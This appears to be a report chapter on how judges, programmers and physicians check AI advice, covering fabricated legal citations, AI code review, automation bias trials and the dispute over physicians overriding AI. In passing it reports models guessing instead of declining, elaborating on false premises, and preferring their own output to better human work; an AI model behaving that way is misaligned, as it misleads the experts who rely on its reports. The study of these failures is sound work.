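Most of what is known about judges' use of AI comes from a survey and individual accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that over 60% of the American federal judges surveyed had used an AI tool in their work at least once, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that among the judges who use AI, 30% use it most often for legal research and fewer than 5% use it to inform or make decisions.

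Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who helped write the survey, compared a model's work with his own. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and nearly 1,000 exhibits. After publishing his ruling on several of the claims, Rodriguez asked a document-review platform running Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its own version of one part. It produced 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. A much more detailed prompt produced specific and accurate findings about how the law had affected campaigners.

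The model applied the same legal test as the judge, but the two sides had disagreed about that test. Rodriguez suspects that the model adopted the plaintiffs' version simply because they had filed more briefs. When a model agrees with a judge on a disputed point, the judge should check the model's reason before treating the agreement as confirmation.

Rodriguez ran the comparison after publication partly because he worries about anchoring, but by then it couldn't improve the ruling. His chambers use another tool to check finished drafts before publication, when changes are still possible. It scores how well each sentence matches the source it cites. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that by 2026 he sometimes also had AI draft a ruling after he had decided the case. He called the technology "just an extra set of eyes".

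### What invented citations show

Many lawyers have not even checked that the cases they cite exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented content, usually case citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By October 10, 2026, the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026).

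The database counts only fabrications that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. It therefore can't show how often models invent cases or whether lawyers are becoming more careless. Part of the rise in recorded fabrications probably comes from wider use of AI and from opponents who now look for fake citations.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes among its early entries *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer filed case law that ChatGPT had fabricated. Searching for the citations in a legal database would have exposed the problem within minutes. Courts have made similar mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that a federal judge in New Jersey blamed a flawed opinion on an intern's use of generative AI, then banned the technology from his chambers.

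The output of specialised legal research tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found invented or unreliable content at rates of 17% to 33% in tools that retrieve real legal sources. It also mentions a new Florida rule under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Anyone with a database can check that a case exists, but checking that it is accurately cited means reading it, because a real case may not support the sentence that cites it. Asking the model that supplied the citation to confirm it is not a substitute for either check.

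### How an AI code reviewer works

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. When someone opens a pull request, software can send an AI model the changed lines, usually with a description and some of the surrounding code. The model returns comments on particular lines, sometimes with replacement code. The programmer then changes the code, replies or dismisses the comment. Some companies also require a person to approve the change, while others accept the AI's approval alone for certain changes.

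Anyone judging an AI reviewer needs to know what share of real defects it finds, how many of its comments are false alarms, how many lead to a fix, and how much time people spend on each comment.

The share of automated code review comments that programmers act on is easy to collect but also easy to misread. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko in which programmers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but cautions that closing a comment doesn't necessarily mean a defect was repaired. A programmer may close a comment because it was wrong, or change the code without fixing the problem. If the comment came with a failing test, rerunning that test after the change is a better way to check whether the problem was fixed.

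Teams also need to read the model's comments, not just its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models code changes that looked right but were wrong. At its high-effort setting, Haiku, the smallest of these models, approved 28 of the wrong changes, though it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A system that merges whatever the model approves would have let all 28 through, but a programmer who read the comments could have caught those 16.

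### People as a filter for the critic

OpenAI had already tested how programmers and an AI critic work together. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in the code, so they knew which bugs a review should find. Contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python also reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

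In the assisted arm, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. On naturally occurring bugs, their reviews were more thorough than those of unaided contractors but contained more invented problems and quibbles. Their reviews had fewer of these than CriticGPT's own but were no more thorough. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added any. They contributed mainly by removing false alarms, perhaps because they had little incentive to look for more bugs when several were already listed.

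CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a first person had rated flawless. When a second person read its objection to such an answer, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters disagreed that strongly only 6% of the time. The comparison makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and a persuasive but wrong objection could also lower a rating. McAleese and colleagues also used short programs and did not test bugs spread across several files.

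### When AI output outruns human review

Programmers now also have far more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

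| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests over this period, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from roughly 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99.

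It is unclear how much harm this did. Programmers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and the available measure of follow-up repairs did not rise either. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that both measures miss many defects and are poor guides to whether the code will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewer may have caught what people would have caught, or some defects may not have surfaced yet. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so results may differ at other firms.

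Human review has changed less in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use got a formal human review, much as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

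An AI reviewer does not necessarily make it easier for human reviewers to keep up. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may have been the most likely to adopt AI review.

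### When a check is worth its cost

An expert with too many flags to check needs a rule for choosing among them. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *L* the loss that acting on it would prevent, and *c* the cost of checking it. Checking is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*

*L* should include only losses that nothing else would prevent. If the company's existing tests would catch a bug anyway, the model's warning about it is worth little.

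Suppose a lawyer's time costs $240 an hour and a programmer's $120. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Does the cited case exist? | Does the case support the argument? | Does the model's failing test reveal a bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work involved | Look it up (2 minutes) | Read the case (40 minutes) | Read and run the test (5 minutes) |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | $8 | $160 | $10 |
| Loss prevented if the flag is right (*L*) | $5,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
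| Share of flags that must be right to break even | 0.16% | 8% | 2% |
| Average gain per flag if 5% are right | $242 | −$60 | $15 |

If only 5% of a model's flags were right, the model would still be worth using for the programmer, but not for the lawyer who has to read whole cases to check them, even though a bad citation costs four times as much as a bug. Looking up a citation costs only $8, so the lawyer should do it for every case in the filing, whether or not the model flags it. Even if only one citation in 500 were invented, each lookup would prevent an average loss of $10.

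The lawyer's other check becomes worthwhile if the model is right more often or checking costs less. If the model quoted the passage behind its objection, as the California assistant does, and the lawyer could settle the objection in 10 minutes, the check would cost $40. Checking a flag that is right 5% of the time would then bring an average gain of $60. For some objections, the lawyer would still have to read the whole case, because a quoted sentence can mean something else in context.

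The programmer must use some judgment with a failing test too, because it proves how the program behaves but not whether that behaviour is wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, most false alarms were about behaviour that was also present in the official fix. A formal proof has the same weakness if it proves a statement other than the one the author meant.

Even at five minutes each, checking a hundred failing tests would take a programmer more than eight hours. A team can reduce the work by having software run every test first, so that people read only the ones that fail.

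## Preventing experts from following wrong advice

Experts cannot check every piece of advice as easily as a programmer can run a test, so they will act on some of it unchecked. The harm depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often experts follow it when it is.

### How a model's advice goes wrong

Some advice contains invented facts. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 responses from a model used in African primary care and found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of them (3.4%). In one response, the model interpreted "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". In another, it classified an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

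Models also guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are not overall error rates, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess at. But a buyer can use them to choose a model that declines more often when it lacks the answer.

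A model may also accept a false premise. Medical Economics (2025) reports that in simulated cases from Mount Sinai researchers, chatbots repeated or elaborated on false medical details up to 83% of the time. Heise's *Medical False Statements* describes a test of 20 models on more than 3.4 million queries, where false claims were particularly misleading when they used professional, clinical language. Experts write their notes in that language, so if a doctor's notes contain a mistake, the model may build on it, and the doctor may take the result as confirmation.

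A model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, as the repeated risk-of-bias ratings in the previous sections showed. A doctor who asks only once cannot know whether another run would have disagreed. A model may also be biased when it compares an expert's work with its own. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work.

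Advice can also be bad even when every statement in it is true. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) found that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) suggests that this is because listing every textbook test has no downside for a model, whereas physicians ration tests and spread them over several visits.

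Omissions are even harder to notice. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is a study of model-written clinical notes in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the study's rates as 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions. Clinicians judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management.

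### Why fluent prose hides the errors

Colleagues who do careless work often write carelessly too, so readers learn to treat clear, well-organised prose as a sign of careful work. But a language model writes just as well when it is wrong. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a trial in which acute-care physicians were willing to act on fabricated research summaries if the writing was polished and well structured.

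Knowing that they are reading a model's output may not help doctors much to spot its errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a study in which junior clinicians spotted only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% spotted none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might have caught more.

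Ashoo also explains why checking takes so long. A doctor can quickly confirm that a cited study exists and contains the quoted result, but working out whether the model has ignored the study's limitations takes longer. To decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient, the doctor may have to reconstruct the whole argument, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Reading the model's explanation doesn't replace this checking, because the model generates the explanation too, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

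### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how physicians respond to errors in a model's advice. This appears to be the trial behind the losses of 14 to 18 points mentioned earlier. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

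*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and supported it with an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case.

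Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those offered advice containing errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians offered the flawed advice also got the leading diagnosis right less often, by 18.3 percentage points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

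If the averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three altered ones was probably nearer 28 points, because the advice on the other three was sound. But part of that gap comes from the help the other group got from AI on the altered cases. Because the trial had no group without AI, it does not show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done alone.

Wrong AI advice can leave experts less accurate than no advice. Bihorac reports on a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline.

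### How much experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question in 2023, before most medical use of language models. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Atman, Uludag and colleagues report a similar test in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). Twenty radiology residents read written reports of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half the estimates were deliberately wrong.

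| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Residents read written cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. When the case described a cancer but the AI gave it a low risk, early-stage residents chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI's estimate was sound.

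Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the advanced residents almost completely and the experienced radiologists only partly. This is possibly because the residents could compare the estimate with findings already described in words, and anyone who knew what those findings meant would notice that a 10% risk did not fit, whereas a mammogram leaves more doubt about what is there. Neither experiment shows how often such errors would occur in practice, because both used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate.

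Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which knowledge also made a difference. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. This result is more encouraging than that of the trial in Pakistan, and the two are hard to reconcile without knowing how difficult each set of cases was. Doctors are probably safest in cases they could have answered without help, which are also the cases where they least need a second opinion.

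### Advice labelled AI and advice labelled human

What is called "automation bias" may be a tendency to trust advice from any source, rather than too much trust in machines. In a randomised study described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought it came from. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

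If so, a label saying "generated by AI" is unlikely to make doctors much more careful. Asking a colleague instead would not remove the problem either, although the colleague may be wrong less often or in different cases. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* points out that software has one advantage, which is that designers can change how it presents its advice, whereas nobody can regulate how doctors advise one another.

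### Harm when errors are rare

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PulmoFoundation, a model that classifies images of lung tissue, and counted its real errors rather than planting any. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, in random order and at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Their accuracy was 91.7% with the model and 83.2% without it. Only the diagnosis made with the model was right in 477 pairs (9.1%), and only the one made without it was right in 32 (0.6%).

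The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 assisted readings, or about one in 44. In Qazi and colleagues' altered arm, it was one in two. The harm from wrong advice is the model's error rate multiplied by the rate at which experts adopt the errors:

- The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, an error rate of 2.3%.
- The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 readings, an adoption rate of 77.5%.
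- 2.3% × 77.5% = 1.8%, so about 18 in every 1,000 readings ended with the model's wrong diagnosis.

This overstates the damage, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. If we count only the 12 where the pathologist had been right, the rate is 2.3% × 10% = 0.23%, or about two spoiled diagnoses per 1,000 readings, compared with 91 corrected ones.

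The harm was small partly because the pathologists and the model often made errors on the same cases. Pathologists working alone were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least 68% of those where the model was wrong. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses in that group were correct, and pathologists gave up 12 of these, or at least three in ten, when they used the model. The model's errors were rare, which also kept the total harm low, but the pathologists were not especially good at spotting them.

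Some of the changes had nothing to do with advice. In 20 of the 32 pairs that got worse, the pathologist had not adopted a wrong prediction. People who read the same slide twice sometimes change their minds, and a few of the 477 improvements probably happened for the same reason.

The result may not carry over to harder tasks. In a separate study of routine patients, Guo and colleagues used the model to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, based on the main tumour. It was wrong in 103 of 386 cases, or 27%. If one in ten wrong predictions turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one there too, this would happen in 27 of every 1,000 cases instead of two.

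Planted errors are still useful, because without them a hospital might wait months to see how its doctors respond to a bad suggestion. But they measure how often doctors follow wrong suggestions, and a hospital has to multiply that rate by its own model's error rate to estimate the harm. Even then, the estimate may be too low, because doctors who have seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row may check the next one less carefully than test participants who see an obvious error early on.

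### When experts reject good advice

Pathologists in the lung trial also made many errors when the model's prediction was right. The published figures imply that this happened in roughly 350 readings, almost four times the 93 that ended with the model's wrong diagnosis. Overall, pathologists who could see PulmoFoundation's predictions were still wrong in about 8% of readings, while the predictions themselves were wrong in 2.3%.

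Ear specialists made both kinds of error in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. In 499 of 1,300 image assessments, the specialist's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's diagnosis and 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it.

Professors rejected the AI's advice more often than residents did, but they were right in only 11 of 26 rejections. Senior residents were right in 14 of 30 and, judging from the figures, junior residents were right in 8 of 48. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the remaining cases.

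Overall, clinicians corrected 384 errors after receiving AI support but changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so bad advice on the main diagnosis cannot explain the change.

Rejecting good advice can look prudent. Cardiologists surveyed by Mahdavi et al. (2026) treated AI recommendations as advisory. When a recommendation contradicted them, they stayed confident in their own view and sought corroboration through more tests, a review of the data or another opinion. They said that being 65% to 69% confident in their own diagnosis would justify disregarding the AI. Whether this threshold is sensible depends on the AI's accuracy. Someone who is right 67% of the time when 67% confident should not overrule a system that is right in 90% of similar disagreements.

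Doctors may be more open to advice outside their own field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, nine primary care physicians left their plans unchanged after seeing AI advice in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones. In the specialist cases, their adherence to recommended practice rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. They had more to gain from advice in those cases but were also less able to recognise a bad suggestion.

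### Judging a remedy by both errors

Any remedy that makes experts more sceptical can reduce their adoption of good advice as well as wrong advice. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases from earlier in this report, the model gave good advice in 80 cases where the clinician was wrong, and wrong advice in 60 cases where the clinician was right. Suppose an on-screen warning cuts the adoption of wrong advice from 40% to 20%, and of good advice from 60% to 40%. The warning would prevent 12 errors but leave 16 others uncorrected. A test that used only wrong advice would miss those 16 errors, so the warning would appear to work.

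The same warning could be worthwhile with a weaker model. If the model could correct only 40 errors and spoil 100 right answers, the warning would prevent 20 errors and cause eight.

Reducing the model's own errors avoids this trade-off. According to Medical Economics, cautionary instructions made the model less likely to elaborate on false details, though it still sometimes did. A hospital can write such instructions once and test them on cases with known false details before any doctor sees the output.

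### General training

A course on AI is the easiest remedy to introduce, but the evidence for it is weak. Every physician in the trial in Pakistan had taken such a course, and 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent substantial harm. Ashoo interprets the trial as showing that training made no difference, but it cannot show this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

The evidence from the residents and the radiologists is stronger for medical knowledge as a protection against wrong advice than for knowledge about AI. A hospital can't give junior staff ten years' experience, but it can avoid leaving them alone with advice they can't judge. It can also train them on the particular model, using examples from the local audit to show where the model is reliable and where it fails. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* suggests this kind of training as a direction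 for research.

Experience with an AI model may not be enough to teach doctors to question its advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. According to DHInsights, doctors in the tests still leaned towards the AI's conclusion after seeing results that contradicted it. If that happens in clinics too, doctors could keep trusting a model even after seeing it fail repeatedly.

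### Judging first and forced reflection

Having experts commit to an answer before seeing the AI's does not clearly improve their final answer. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became progressively less reliable. Physicians who recorded their own judgment first were no more accurate overall. The veterinary radiologists who judged first were misled less by the AI's wrong results but also gained less from its right ones, which may explain why such experiments find no overall effect.

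Another approach is to make people stop and reconsider. Before language models existed, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught medical trainees strategies for catching their own biases and found no benefit. Sánchez adds that such training has had inconsistent results more generally. Reconsidering also does little for a doctor who doesn't know that a disease exists, and according to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge cause diagnostic errors about as often as biases do.

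A specific question may be more useful than a general instruction to reflect. In a preprint that Bihorac describes, medical students in China used either an AI that gave answers on request or one that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access, 24.6% of those who had started with the questions solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The study tested learning, not resistance to bad advice. It also used only one case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students.

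In a comparable design for experts, those who disagreed with the model would answer a question about a particular finding, such as what the drooping eyelids suggest. This would take far less time than a checklist on every case, but nobody seems to have tested whether it keeps experts from following wrong advice.

### Evidence the expert can check

Explaining a model's advice often fails to prevent over-reliance, though it is a common remedy. In Jabbour's study, clinicians regained little of the accuracy they had lost to a biased model when they were shown which parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones were not significantly better than no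 explanation.

A model's explanation supports its answer, so it will usually make a wrong answer more convincing. Evidence is more useful when it exists independently of the model and the expert can inspect it quickly, like the case-file quotations in the Californian court assistant. In the myasthenia case, the software could have required a link to the muscle test. There was no such test, so the link would have failed, making the invention obvious.

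This protects against invented facts but not against bad reasoning from true ones. The model could have cited the woman's real symptoms and still reached the wrong diagnosis. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians catch errors when every citation is accurate and only the conclusion is wrong.

### Silence when the model is unsure

Software can try to keep doctors from following wrong advice by showing a model's advice only when its confidence is above a threshold. The model will then make fewer errors, provided its confidence tracks its accuracy. Guo and colleagues worked out thresholds for PulmoFoundation's cancer calls on routine patients. On biopsies, the model's confidence met the threshold in 68.8% of 250 cases, and all of those calls were right. On frozen sections, which pathologists read during surgery, it met the threshold in 83.0% of 271 cases, and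 99.1% of those calls were right.

Those figures are probably a little optimistic. The researchers fixed the required accuracy in advance, but they used the same patients to choose the cut-offs that met it. And even 172 correct calls in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

Withholding advice also has a drawback, because it removes help from the hardest cases. Suppose a model gives no advice on the 200 of 1,000 cases where its confidence is lowest, and its advice would have been right on 130 of them and wrong on 70. An expert who is right on 60% of these cases, independently of the model, would make 52 errors that the model could correct and give 42 right answers that it could spoil. If she adopts half of the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong, showing them prevents 26 errors and causes 21, so withholding them makes her slightly less accurate. If she adopts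 40% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones, withholding them makes her slightly more accurate.

Experts may also take the absence of an AI warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large. Software that withholds an opinion should therefore display a notice that it has done so. It could also show relevant passages without a verdict, which helped novice fact-checkers on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

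### Helping experts accept good advice

Remedies for under-reliance have had less attention, although they may prevent more errors when the model is strong. One is to make sure experts see the advice, as the kidney trial did. Another is coaching and feedback, which accompanied a fall in ignored alerts in Kenya.

Experts also need to know how often they are right to reject a model's advice. A department could show each doctor how often she was right when she overruled the model and when she deferred to it, for each type of case. An ear specialist who is right in a third of her rejections would have reason to reconsider a case before overruling the model again. If she is right in 80% of them, the department should let her keep using her own judgment and find out what the model is missing.

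Such feedback may teach people to agree with the model. The comparison must therefore use an independent reference standard rather than the model's answer, and include cases where people were wrong to defer to the model. These cases will be rare if the model is good, so a department may have to plant a few errors in training cases. It should tell staff that it does this and keep the altered cases out of patient care.

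When a disagreement is important and the reference standard will arrive too late to help, a cheap additional check is often better than relying on either side's confidence. The cardiologists' instinct to look for corroboration is sound in such cases, as long as the check could change the decision. For example, a repeat blood test that would distinguish between two diagnoses is worth ordering, but a scan that would leave both possible only adds to the cost of using a model that already recommends too many tests.

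## Deciding who has the last word and who is liable

If the expert and the model still disagree after every practical check, most arrangements leave the decision to the expert. That is easy to defend when the expert is more accurate, but harder when the model alone does better, as GPT-5 did in the kidney trial, because an expert who overrules a better model may often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

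### A model that outscored physicians

The best-known evidence that a model alone can beat doctors is Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), says that physicians without references solved 22% of the hard cases.

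*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. Another model grades the final diagnosis, and software adds up the cost of the tests.

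In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one questions expensive tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795.

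The panel improved accuracy less than this case suggests. o3 was right in 78.6% of all 304 cases without the panel and 81.9% with it, though average costs fell from $7,850 to $4,735. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) says that better underlying models also explain much of the improvement in the *Science* study. A hospital that uses a strong general model may therefore have to decide who has the last word, even if it never buys a specialized diagnostic system.

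### What the simulation leaves out

The gatekeeper answered questions in clear clinical language. If someone ordered a test that was not in the case file, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. Real patients, by contrast, forget symptoms and misunderstand questions, and someone has to examine them.

The hard cases included only patients with diseases notable enough to write up, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious illness in a healthy person. The emergency cases are a better guide to routine work because they came from records of ordinary American emergency visits. But, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better.

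The choice of physicians also favoured the system, because all of them were generalists and a hospital would usually send such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

The published studies compare MAI-DxO with physicians working without AI. They do not test physicians who can see the system's diagnosis and overrule it, which is the most important omission for deciding who should have the last word. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could help fill this gap if it records both the physician's opinion and the system's.

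### The dispute over human overrides

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that physicians who correct an AI may soon make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their essay. The essay's main evidence is the pooled analysis of 106 experiments described earlier, in which people working with a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

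The essay's explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine with chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. They expect AI to be ready to do some, and perhaps many, clinical tasks autonomously by 2030.

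The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because both players see the whole board and the rules settle who has won. The essay acknowledges that most of the medical evidence comes from simulations. The pooled results describe how people have used advice so far, but the formula earlier in this report shows that an expert can still improve on a better model by rejecting its errors more often than its correct answers. Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake: Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

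The American Medical Association (AMA) and five specialty societies set out the opposing view in a joint statement on September 30, 2026. Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had said a day earlier that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". An OpenAI official told the same summit that it is malpractice not to get one.

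The six groups replied that such claims diminish physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. They wrote that physicians judge patients in context, ask questions and take responsibility for the care they provide. The passages Littrell quotes contain no evidence that physicians' overrides improve accuracy. But the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, criticised the evidence in the *JAMA* essay, noting that some of its studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments.

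### What the expert adds

The best reason to let the expert decide is that she may know something the model doesn't. Vyonne Njeri could listen to the baby's heart, and a doctor at the bedside may see that a patient looks far sicker than you would expect from the notes. MAI-DxO weakens this argument a little, because a model that asks questions can get some of the missing information, but the model still depends on someone else to notice what nobody thought to ask about.

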